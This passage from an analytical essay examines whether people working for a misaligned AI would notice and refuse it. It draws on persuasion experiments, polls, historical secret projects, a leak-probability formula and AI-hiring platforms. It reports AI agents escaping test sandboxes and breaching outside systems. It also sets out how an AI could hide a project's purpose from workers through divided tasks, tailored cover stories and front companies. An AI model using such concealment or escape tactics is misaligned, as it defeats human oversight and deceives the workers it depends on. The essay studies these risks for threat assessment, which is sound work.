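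The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This suggests that workers may not see through a false account of an AI's aims, at least in a single conversation.

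In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised 21.3 pence more per person and professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

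Shorter follow-ups found the same fading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. That follow-up was part of a project with over 76,000 participants and 19 models, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue with a textbook-style correction of common myths, and the AI's early lead had shrunk after two months.

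None of this shows that an AI could keep people loyal for years. The participants were paid survey-takers talking to strangers, and they risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy. A power engineer who works for a misaligned AI might lose friends over it, and will hear the other side from colleagues, relatives and newspapers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not hold when the stakes are higher or when people already know each other.

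But an AI that runs a workplace could talk to each worker repeatedly. Suppose each talk moves a worker's opinion 13 points and 40% of the accumulated shift remains a month later. With one talk a month, the worker's opinion would eventually be about 22 points above where it started just after each talk, and about 9 points above just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which it may not, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset that follows 770 Italian adults through four waves of conversations with AI, could help answer it.

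Short-lived persuasion may still be enough. If an alarming report comes out on Monday and the crew votes on Friday whether to walk out, it matters little that the effect of the AI's arguments will have faded by spring. The AI's case is also easier to make, since it is asking people to keep working and keep their wages. In the worked example, it would need to keep only half the workforce from joining the walkout.

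### Exposure and distrust

The events of 2026 suggest that the public does sometimes find out. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, counted AISI's report as the third major disclosure in three weeks of AI agents affecting real systems during tests. OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test environment and breached production systems, and Anthropic's had compromised three organizations. According to DHInsights, Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company. The companies and a government institute published these incidents from their own tests, and journalists reported them.

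These cases came to light because the agents left traces. AISI's security team, for example, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. An agent that did its job and waited would give a security team nothing to notice. Because undiscovered deceptions can't appear in the record, four disclosures in a summer show that people can catch this behavior, but not what fraction of it they catch.

Public distrust is easier to measure. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, though nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. Scripps News's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported a poll in which 64% held that view. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, described in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*, found that 73% thought AI companies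 had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

People who distrust AI in general still use it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (the question changed slightly in between), and that 38% of employed adults use them at work. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% said AI was bad for society but half said it was good for them personally. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Lakshya Jain) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A technician could answer all of these questions pessimistically and still see nothing wrong at their own site.

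Distrust of AI could matter a great deal once there is something to react to, because it raises the suspicion that people start with. In the example above, an ambiguous incident convinced the technician who started at 40% but not the one who started at 10%. However, the crew would probably hear of such an incident from a company or a government, and many people distrust those too. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and that about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

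Politics also divides people over AI risk, so workers would already disagree about whom to believe when warned that a particular system was misaligned. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

### Signs of a wrong judgement

The claim that workers would know if an AI were misaligned is probably too optimistic if it rests on a national poll or the system's clean record. The poll concerns AI in general, and a patient misaligned AI would have a clean record too. It is more useful to ask what the workers the AI depends on would see if it were misaligned but not if it were loyal. If nobody can name anything, their willingness to keep working is no evidence that the AI deserves their cooperation. It is also a bad sign if the only people able to examine the system work for the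 company that profits from it, because the workers would then depend on that company to tell them about any misalignment.

The opposite mistake is to assume that people will stay fooled. It often rests on a version of the 2023 story that leaves out the researcher's hint and the debit card, or on opinions that researchers measured minutes after a chat. People who make this mistake usually haven't asked how soon somebody with access could find out, and whether that person could act or would have to convince the crew first. AISI's agents misbehaved over four days in July 2026, but once the security alert came, AISI's staff ended every run within an hour, without having to persuade anyone else to do it.

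## Judging whether a divided project could hide its purpose from its workers

The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code could read all of it, but people on a large project usually see only a small part, and whoever runs the project can choose parts that look harmless. Dividing the work can therefore keep workers from seeing anything as strange as the CAPTCHA request that made the worker suspicious in 2023.

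### How dividing the work hides its purpose

Suppose a carmaker wants to develop a truck without its own staff finding out. It divides the work into tasks that don't reveal the truck. One team designs a large battery, another designs a suspension arm, and a third writes software that balances loads. Each task would make sense for many products.

Managers give each team a cover story, which has to fit everything the team can see. For example, they might tell the battery team that it is building backup power for hospitals. But if the battery has to survive ten years of driving over potholes, someone will wonder why a hospital would need that.

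Someone has to fit the parts together. If the project is secretly building a truck, a few engineers have to know about the truck so they can catch problems such as a battery that is too wide for the frame. They can send the battery team a new width without explaining why, but the project stays secret only if these engineers don't tell anyone about the truck.

Managers can also tell workers openly that the purpose is secret, without giving a cover story. The workers then know they haven't been told the purpose, and they have to trust whoever is keeping it from them.

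### The Manhattan Project

The American project that built the first atomic bombs relied mainly on open secrecy. Contractors employed about 125,000 people at the peak in June 1944, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Manhattan Project employment graph 1942-1946*, and about 600,000 worked on the project before it closed at the end of 1946. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimated that about 485,000 of them, or roughly 0.4% of Americans, had joined by August 1945. He assumed that 17% of the workforce left each month. At that rate the average job lasted about six months, so most workers would have left long before the first bomb was built.

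The Manhattan Project was too large to hide, but the government kept its purpose secret from most of its workers. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares its plant, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge in Tennessee had 75,000 residents and Hanford in Washington State had 50,000, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*. Both towns were missing from maps, but people who lived nearby could hardly overlook them. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* reports that only project officials and top scientists knew the project's purpose. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked in his job interview what he would be doing, and the interviewer told him only that it was secret.

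General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later described his rule as letting each person know everything the job required and nothing else. The best-known example is the uranium operators at Oak Ridge, many of them young women just out of high school. They watched needles on panels and turned knobs to keep the readings within a set range, while the machines behind the panels separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the ordinary kind. An operator could do this well without knowing what uranium was, because the task required no information beyond the needle's position.

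There is no reliable count of the people who knew the project's aim. Life magazine guessed in 1945 that a few dozen understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand more knew it involved atoms. That estimate is probably too low, since scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, discussed the work fairly freely among themselves.

The most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos, where the parts of the project came together. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team there, gave Soviet agents a detailed account of the plutonium bomb, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, passed them information independently. Soviet scientists also found a clue without help from spies. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the silence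 was a sign of a secret bomb project.

None of this reached the panel operators. The Soviet government had its own reasons to keep quiet, and most workers learned what they had helped to make on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. A leak gives workers more leverage only if it reaches people who could refuse to work. Even if these workers had known, it might not have mattered, because the country was at war and many of them would probably have stayed.

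### Project Azorian

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank northwest of Hawaii. The CIA decided to lift it from more than three miles down with a giant claw hung from a purpose-built ship. A 618-foot ship would be hard to hide, and the Soviet Union would probably protect the wreck if it learned the ship's purpose, so the agency needed a cover story. In November 1970 the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner. The ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, was officially a mining vessel that would collect lumps of manganese ore from the seabed.

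Deep-sea mining made a good cover, partly because few outsiders could have known what a seabed mining ship ought to look like. A 1974 memo that Gizmodo quotes called the industry "particularly suitable" as a cover because it was new and might be very profitable. According to Southern Fried Science, the CIA paid for research into whether such mining would make money.

Aid, Burr and Blanton (2010), in *Project Azorian*, used the CIA's declassified history of the operation to show how well the cover held up at sea. Two Soviet naval vessels watched the ship for almost 14 days in the summer of 1974 while it worked on the wreck. The crew stacked crates on the helicopter deck in case the Soviets tried to land, but nobody came aboard. From that distance, an observer would have seen a ship holding its position over deep water, as a mining ship would.

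The previous November, a strike by the Marine Engineers Benevolent Association had held up the ship's fitting out in California. The lift was possible only during ten weeks of good weather, from July to mid-September, so CIA officials feared that the strike would delay it by a whole year. The strikers presumably thought they were delaying a mining ship. Workers can have power over a project without knowing its purpose, but they can't use that power to oppose the purpose, and a crew that strikes over pay will go back to work once it gets the pay.

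The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* traces the failure of the cover to a burglary. In June 1974 thieves broke into the offices of the Summa Corporation, a Hughes company, and took a document that linked Hughes to the CIA and the ship. To get it back, the agency called in the FBI, which brought in the Los Angeles police, and the search started rumors. According to Bennett (2024), *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*, the Los Angeles Times based its story of February 7, 1975 on talk among local law enforcement officers. The day before, President Ford had approved a second attempt to lift the wreck. William Colby, the CIA's director, persuaded other news organizations to hold back for some weeks, but in March the columnist Jack Anderson told the full story on his national broadcast. Ford cancelled the second attempt in June, and by the end of that month a Soviet ship was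 guarding the site.

So the secret came out through people who had no part in it, and the effort to protect it brought more of them in.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, had much less to disguise, because its employees really did build and sell code machines. Most of them didn't know who owned the company or that many of the machines produced codes American spies could break.

*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, describes Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, using internal histories by the CIA and the BND, the West German intelligence service. The two agencies controlled the company from 1970. It sold to more than 120 countries, and at times messages encrypted on its machines made up about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded.

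According to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's article, the agencies paid about \$5.75 million for the company. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which can be registered without naming an owner. According to the BND's history, the law firm earned its yearly fee less for its work than for "their silence and acceptance". Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved. The payroll grew to more than 250, and over the years hundreds of employees did not know about the CIA's role. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, helped design the machines. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else.

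Some employees became suspicious. Peter Frutiger, an engineer, went to Damascus several times to deal with Syrian complaints about the machines and apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. The NSA then complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. According to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, the chief executive, who knew the secret, fired Frutiger in 1977. The CIA was furious because it would rather have kept him on the payroll and quiet.

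Hans Buehler, a salesman, did not know the machines he sold were rigged. Iran arrested him in 1992 and held him for nine months. According to the Crypto Museum, he then broke a non-disclosure agreement and accused the company in the press of serving German and American intelligence. The chief executive fired him on March 10, 1993, again against the wishes of the two agencies. A week later Buehler called a phone number he had found in his pocket, and Frutiger answered.

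The operation continued even though two former employees could now share what they knew and the newspapers had the accusation. The News International reports that the company dismissed the story as "an unbelievable conspiracy theory". The BND left in the early 1990s because it thought the risk of exposure was too great. The CIA bought its share and continued the operation until 2018. Proof became public only in 2020, when journalists obtained the two agencies' own histories.

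Frutiger discovered the secret because his job let him test whether the machines did what they were supposed to do. A bookkeeper there could have worked for decades without noticing anything wrong. Other employees came to suspect that the company was helping Western intelligence. They told Miller that they felt betrayed when they learned the truth, on their customers' behalf as well as their own.

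### A formula for leaks

Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, told President Ford that covert operations now required briefing so many people that "it is bound to leak", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, expressed a similar idea as a formula to try to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing could not last.

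Let $p$ be the chance that one person who knows the secret gives it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If $N$ people know it, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is $(1-p)^N$, and the chance that at least one doesn't is $1-(1-p)^N$. Grimes uses this last quantity as the rate at which leaks occur. If leaks occur at random at that rate, the chance that the secret comes out within $t$ years is

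$P = 1 - e^{-t\,(1-(1-p)^N)}$

To estimate $p$, Grimes used three exposed secrets. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance program, after about six years. Peter Buxtun revealed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, 25 years after the study became unethical. Frederic Whitehurst revealed unsound forensic work at the FBI after about six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for $p$. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 and got $p \approx 4.09 \times 10^{-6}$, or about four in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee figure was almost the same, but the FBI figure was 60 times higher. Grimes then used the lowest figure because it favors the conspirators.

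Within weeks, Grimes (2016) published a fix, titled *Correction*. It explains that the original formula was wrong when the number of people who know the secret changes over time, because it multiplied all the elapsed time by the latest leak rate. As conspirators died, the chance that the secret had already come out appeared to fall, which is impossible. The corrected version adds up the leak rate over time. When $N$ stays constant, both versions reduce to the formula above. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) uses the corrected version for groups that grow.

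If all 125,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak had known its aim, the chance that all of them would keep it secret for a year would be about 0.60, which gives a leak rate of 0.40 a year. Over three years, the chance of exposure would be $1 - e^{-0.40 \times 3}$, or about 70%. If only 1,000 people knew, the leak rate would be 0.0041 a year, and the chance of exposure over three years would be about 1%. The table gives the results for other numbers of people and for the higher $p$ from the FBI case.

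| People who know the secret | Chance of exposure in three years, with $p$ from PRISM | With $p$ from the FBI case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 94% |
| 125,000 | 70% | 95% |

The 95% at the bottom is the most the formula can give over three years, however many people know. Grimes defines the rate as the average number of leaks per year, but uses $1-(1-p)^N$, which is the chance of at least one leak in a year and can't exceed 1. Using the true average, $Np$, would raise the 70% to 78%. The two formulas give nearly the same result for small groups.

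The gap between 1% and 70% depends entirely on who counts as knowing. Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of the deception, so the Oak Ridge operators don't count. An operator who told her family everything about her job would have described only needles and knobs. Compartmentalization therefore lowers $N$, the number of people who count as knowing, without shrinking the workforce.

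But if $N$ counts only the people who know the secret, the estimate of $p$ should too, and the 1% then looks too low. Grimes estimated $p$ by treating every NSA employee as a person who knew about PRISM, and he says that the real number was probably far lower. If it was 1,000 (an invented figure), each of them was about 30 times more likely to talk than his estimate implies, and a secret among 1,000 people has a 29% chance of coming out in three years.

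Estimating $p$ from exposed conspiracies is also open to dispute, because the sample excludes secrets that never came out. If there are many of these, people keep secrets better than the three cases suggest. Grimes raises this problem but thinks his other choices, which all favor the conspirators, more than make up for it. He also points out that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But nobody knows how many secrets have survived, so nobody can calculate the size of the error.

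Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose and end a conspiracy, which is not always true. Fuchs leaked secrets about the bomb, and the project continued undisturbed. Buehler went to the newspapers, and Crypto AG stayed in business for another 25 years. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his FBI superiors, who ignored them. The formula is therefore better for estimating the chance that somebody talks than the chance that the workers hear what was said and believe it.

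### When an AI fits the parts together

If an AI does the work of the carmaker's few engineers, no human has to know about the truck. The AI writes the battery team's instructions, checks the result and sends corrections. In Grimes's formula, $N$ is then zero, and so is the chance of exposure. Fuchs and Hall could leak the bomb's secrets because people had to design it, but an AI in charge of a divided project might not need anyone in their position.

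An AI could also give every worker a cover story and adjust it when the worker noticed something odd. The Manhattan Project's managers had no time to do this for 125,000 people.

An AI could still reveal the project's purpose, however. If many copies run the project, each copy knows something, and people may be able to read their messages and written reasoning in logs. AISI's security team caught its agents through the traces they left. There is no estimate of $p$ for such a system, and one can't be inferred from the figure for human conspirators.

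Physical work also limits how much an AI can hide, because the people at the last stage see the finished product. The Glomar Explorer's cover story was manganese mining, but the crew could not have kept believing it after hauling up part of a submarine. An AI could use robots for the last stage, but an AI with robots that good would depend less on workers anyway. Seeing the finished product would not reveal its purpose if it looked ordinary, as a data center would, since it has the same pumps whether it serves a misaligned AI or a bank.

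An AI's project would still be exposed to discovery by outsiders, which Grimes leaves out. Large purchases are hard to hide because they affect everyone else in the market. By Denain and Rivière's figures, an AI that wanted 100,000 humanoid robots would need a fifth of the world's yearly output of reducer gears. It could spread the orders over fifty front companies so that no supplier knew who the buyer was, but other robot makers would still face shortages and higher prices, and would ask why.

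Payments can also expose a hidden project. Bennett quotes court statements in which CIA officials explained why they would not reveal how they had paid for the Glomar Explorer. The agency used intermediaries "to break the payor-payee chain", and its finance director said that naming one of them would let outsiders trace other secret operations. Every intermediary is a weak point. Crypto AG's law firm knew that it was hiding somebody and was paid largely for its silence. An AI that pays through banks and companies would usually need people in similar positions, who would know that there was a secret even if they didn't know what it was.

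Permits and power connections leave records outside the project. A large site needs a grid connection, so a utility knows roughly how much electricity it uses, and a local authority may have its building plans. If the owner has declared a warehouse but the building draws as much power as a steelworks, anyone who sees both records could notice the contradiction.

Suppliers could also compare what they have been told. If an AI gives ten suppliers ten different cover stories, any of the 45 possible pairs could discover a mismatch by talking. If it gives all ten the same story, each supplier can still check it against its own part of the work, and a story that explains one part well may explain another badly. Frutiger and Buehler made contact without trying to find each other, and suppliers in the same trade meet at conferences every year.

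But this evidence is also divided up. The utility sees the power, the bank sees the payments and the gear maker sees its orders, and none of them has a reason to put these together. Flyorov was already interested in fission when he noticed the missing papers, while the Soviet crews who watched the Glomar Explorer for two weeks accepted what they saw. Someone has to be looking for a hidden project and have the right to ask for the records. It also helps if a clerk who notices a strange invoice has somewhere to report it and is protected by rules for doing so. Officials might want to use an AI system to compare millions of records, but they would need to be confident that it had no reason to overlook the pattern.

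### Which projects could stay hidden

Hiding a project's existence is different from hiding its purpose. The table applies the evidence above to four kinds of project that an AI might run.

| Project | Could its existence stay hidden? | Could its purpose stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret control of an ordinary company | No need to hide it | Yes, possibly for decades, as at Crypto AG |
| Data centers that do normal work and also serve the AI's own goals | No need to hide them | Yes, from the people who maintain them |
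| A project with an unmistakable final product | Only if it is small | Until the last stage, as with the Glomar Explorer |
| Mass production of robots or chips through front companies | No, because of its orders, power use and staff | Doubtful, since buyers on that scale attract questions |

The last row concerns an AI that tries to conceal the expansion, but a misaligned AI might not need to. Robot factories and chip plants are legal, governments compete to attract them, and the owner can describe them accurately. Workers would know what their factory makes and where the products go. The only hidden fact would be that the company's decisions come from an AI with aims its developers would reject. Workers could not learn this even if they knew every detail of the production line, just as Crypto AG's staff could not learn who owned the company by building its machines.

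How long a project must stay secret matters as much as its size. In all three historical cases, the public learned the truth after the main work was over. Truman announced the atomic bomb after it had been dropped, the Los Angeles Times reported the submarine lift six months after it happened, and Miller's article appeared two years after the CIA sold off Crypto AG's assets. Exposure did prevent a second attempt to raise the submarine. But an AI that must keep its purpose secret only until it can do without its workers has to do so for a few years, not half a century. Anyone who argues that a project is too big to stay secret should therefore say when it would be exposed and whether the AI would still need its workers then.

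People are most likely to notice a project's hidden purpose when its product or scale is unusual, or when someone sees the whole project at some stage. They are least likely to notice when the AI uses an ordinary business for the work that business already does. Asking about the workers' tasks will then reveal very little. An investigator would learn more by finding out who owns the company, who pays it and who can change its instructions, and by checking whether any of them cannot be identified.

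## Weighing the pay and profit that keep people at work

The third of the five questions, motive, is whether the people an AI depends on would want to stop it once they know what it is. Suppose an investigator traces a data center's instructions to a misaligned AI, and all 10,000 people who maintain the site believe the findings. Many may still come to work because they have rent to pay. Workers, their employer and the state that taxes the employer could all distrust the AI and still have different reasons to keep supplying it.

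### Workers, companies and states

A worker who quits in protest loses their wage and may lose other pay under their contract, such as a large bonus that goes only to people who stay until the end of the year. The site almost certainly keeps running anyway. A worker can therefore want the AI stopped without wanting to be the one who quits.

Managers have more at stake. Their company has promised customers computing power and would owe them damages if it stopped delivering. It has probably borrowed money to build the site. Shareholders can replace managers who close a profitable business because of a suspicion. If the managers also expect a rival to take their customers and run the same AI, they may conclude that closing would ruin the company without stopping the AI.

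A state gets taxes and jobs from the site and worries about other states. The economist Thompson (2025) notes in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that the American and Chinese governments have a strong incentive to race each other to advanced AI. But a state, unlike a company, can order every company in its territory to stop at the same time. Managers who would never close their site alone might accept such an order, or even quietly ask for one, because their domestic rivals would have to close too. Foreign rivals would remain, and a state that fears them is reluctant to stop alone, much like the managers.

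When managers say that competition prevents them from stopping, the next question is whether anyone has authority over their competitors too.

### Two investment firms

Fear of rivals can also affect how closely a company watches its AI. *Takeover Not Required* is an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to stop AI development before systems become too powerful to control. The essay is part of a series that presents its writers' own views, not the institute's. It describes two hypothetical investment firms that use equally capable AIs to choose trades. At the first firm, a whole team asks the AI to explain its recommendations, studies its code and runs simulations before anyone trades. The second firm follows its AI blindly.

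Once AIs reliably beat human traders, a trading firm that gives up control to them makes far more money than one that keeps it, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The essayist thinks the same will happen in other industries, and that companies that insist on keeping control will lose to companies that don't.

One objection is that liability, reputation and regulation also influence companies. Suppose, for illustration, that each trade earns \$10 on average, and that a firm that checks every trade makes 100 a day while one that doesn't makes 10,000. Over 250 trading days, the careful firm earns \$250,000 and the other earns \$25 million. Checking every trade pays only if it prevents more than \$24.75 million a year in bad trades, lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It won't prevent that much if the AI's advice is as reliable as the essayist assumes. In a business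 where a single mistake can cost that much, such as running a chemical plant, the careful firm could be more profitable.

The example also leaves out the options in between. The careful firm's team can check 100 trades a day, so it could check a random 100 out of 10,000, and the firm would keep nearly all the extra profit. A regulator could require every firm to do this, so none would lose business by it.

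However, these pressures mostly punish visible harm. A misaligned AI that still needed people would try to avoid causing such harm, so the firm that trusted it would have satisfied customers and no lawsuits. Liability is also limited by what a firm is worth. A firm worth \$50 million can lose only \$50 million, whether its AI causes \$60 million in damage or helps bring about a takeover, after which there may be no independent court to sue in. The objection therefore applies better to careless AI systems than to patient ones.

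### Jobs posted by AI agents

People can already choose to work for AI systems. RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search profiles of people, post tasks and pay for them. Agents can connect through an API, an interface for software, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

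For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 postings visible on the site on February 20. The site gives each poster an ID that shows how they connected. The website's ordinary pages accounted for 204 postings, the API for 52 and MCP for 47, so 99 postings, or 32.7%, came through channels built for software. They call this a lower bound on automated posting, because software can also operate a web browser. The number posted by autonomous AI could be lower than 99, since a person can write a simple script or tell an agent exactly what to post.

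Some of the jobs were clearly posted automatically. One account posted 20 jobs a median of 28 seconds apart. Other postings told workers to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use. But the researchers found direct evidence only of people using automation for abuse. They had suggestive evidence of agents doing things their users hadn't approved, and no evidence that outsiders had hijacked an agent.

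Mehta and Deshkumar each labeled every posting independently. They agreed closely on which ones raised security concerns (Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They then sorted the abusive postings into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Postings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Creating email accounts in bulk for someone else |
| Posing as another person | 4 | Attending job interviews under another engineer's profile |
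| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account for \$1 |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Opening accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The library calls look harmless and may have been. The table includes them because a program wrote the request and collected the answers, so a worker saw only a small part of whatever the program was doing. The worker also couldn't tell that the requester was a program. The site listed the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through the software channels.

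The sample is small and comes from the site's first two weeks. More than half of the postings date from launch week, when early users were trying things out. The totals also don't quite match, because the six classes contain 35 postings but the researchers count 51 abusive ones when they test their defenses. Those defenses are seven simple rules, such as flagging any posting that moves payment or contact off the site. The rules caught all 51 and wrongly flagged one harmless posting. However, the researchers tested them on the postings they had just studied, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and posters could reword their requests to avoid them.

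Mehta and Deshkumar also propose limiting how fast an account can post, requiring a person to approve risky tasks, and accurately labeling whether a posting came from software. They want payment rules that stop requesters from closing a job without paying, and controls in the agents' software that block high-risk hiring. An accurate label would help a worker who cares who the requester is, but it would not reduce the worker's need for money.

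### Many sign-ups and few finished jobs

The number of people willing to sign up for RentAHuman looks very large. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported 81,000 registered people soon after the launch, Mehta and Deshkumar reported 539,000 within two weeks, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported more than 776,000. All these numbers come from the site. Its homepage now advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't say how many tasks people have completed. Not everyone with a profile wants work, and JURIST's commentator signed up mainly out of curiosity.

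There seem to be far fewer employers than workers. The News International counted about 80 active agents, roughly one for every thousand people. Heise's *Rent a human* notes that people write some of the requests, and Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that people often seemed to be setting up or testing the tasks. A WIRED reporter, Reece Rogers, offered his time for \$5 an hour. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself. When he hesitated over a flower delivery, one agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task had turned out to be advertising for AI startups.

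Mehta and Deshkumar's figures also suggest that few people got work. The 303 postings in their data offered places for 12,049 workers. By one of their counts, only 0.8% of those places were filled, and by another, about 2.4%. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no worker assigned. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it as instructed, and never heard back.

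The site therefore gives better evidence about the supply of labor than about the demand for it. Tens of thousands of applications arrived in two weeks, and most of the applicants couldn't know who was asking. The posting about one-time passcodes received 79 applications. Applying takes almost no effort, and these were small jobs with a median pay of \$25, so nobody can tell how many applicants would have gone through with the abusive ones. An AI that wanted people for routine errands probably wouldn't run short of applicants, but maintaining a power plant takes trained staff who turn up every day.

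### Shops with an AI manager

Two small businesses run by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, are closer to regular employment. In April 2026 the company opened a shop called Andon Market and put an AI agent, Luna, in charge. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had \$100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It posted job ads, held interviews and hired staff, but it also made mistakes with work schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need.

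At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona hired two baristas and managed them through Slack, a messaging service. According to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a screen on the café's wall showed that its starting funds had fallen 93.8% in under three months, from 300,000 kronor to 18,486. This may overstate the trading losses, because opening a café brings one-off costs. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* mentions a \$13,000 deposit among Mona's first tasks and revenue of over \$4,000 in the first 14 days.

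The staff knew that an AI managed them, and they could see it making mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", and they kept working. In San Francisco, Felix Johnson took the job even though he had been wary of AI job scams, according to an interview reported by Moneywise. In Pirate Wires's *The First Human Fired by AI*, another employee there says it was the easiest job he had ever had.

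These workers doubted the AI's competence, but none seems to have thought it dangerous. They also had little reason to worry about their pay. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their wages. A café that loses nearly all its money can keep its baristas only while someone else pays them, so these cases don't show whether an AI could retain workers with its own profits. Mona and Luna are early attempts, though, and later models may be better at business.

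Andon Labs' handling of a dismissal somewhat supports the objection about liability and reputation. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, the company asked Luna to review an employee's attendance. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. Human staff then checked the legal and ethical issues and carried out the dismissal. So a company with legal duties to its workers did keep a person in charge of the decision. But Andon Labs runs the shop as a public experiment and has no rival to fear, so it gives up much less by checking carefully than the investment firm would.

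### Why a superintelligence might pay

Thompson asks whether an AI far more capable than people would pay them at all. In his model, a superintelligence places no value on human welfare and wants something that people own, such as zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or punish the AI, for instance by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access.

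The AI would most like to steal without punishment, then to trade, and least of all to steal and be punished. Whether it trades therefore depends on whether people would really punish it. Let $H$ be the harm to people if they let the theft pass, and $C$ what it costs them to take the zinc back and impose the punishment. They will punish the theft only if

$C < H$

If punishing the theft would cost less than the theft, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If punishing would cost more, the threat isn't credible and the AI steals the zinc.

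Thompson then makes people weaker in three steps.

| Situation | What still protects people | What a patient AI does |
|---|---|---|
| People can't punish it, but can move to the territory of a rival superintelligence | The threat to leave | Takes part of the zinc |
| A single superintelligence rules, and nobody can leave | Its interest in having zinc to take next year | Taxes them and leaves enough to keep them producing |
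| The AI has only one chance to take anything | People make only what they need themselves unless it pays first | Pays in advance |

Patience matters because stealing everything now reduces what there is to take later. Let $S$ be what the AI gains by taking everything this year, $s$ what it can still take in each later year if it does that, and $T$ what it gets each year from taxing. Let $\delta$ be how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The AI prefers taxing if

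$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T$

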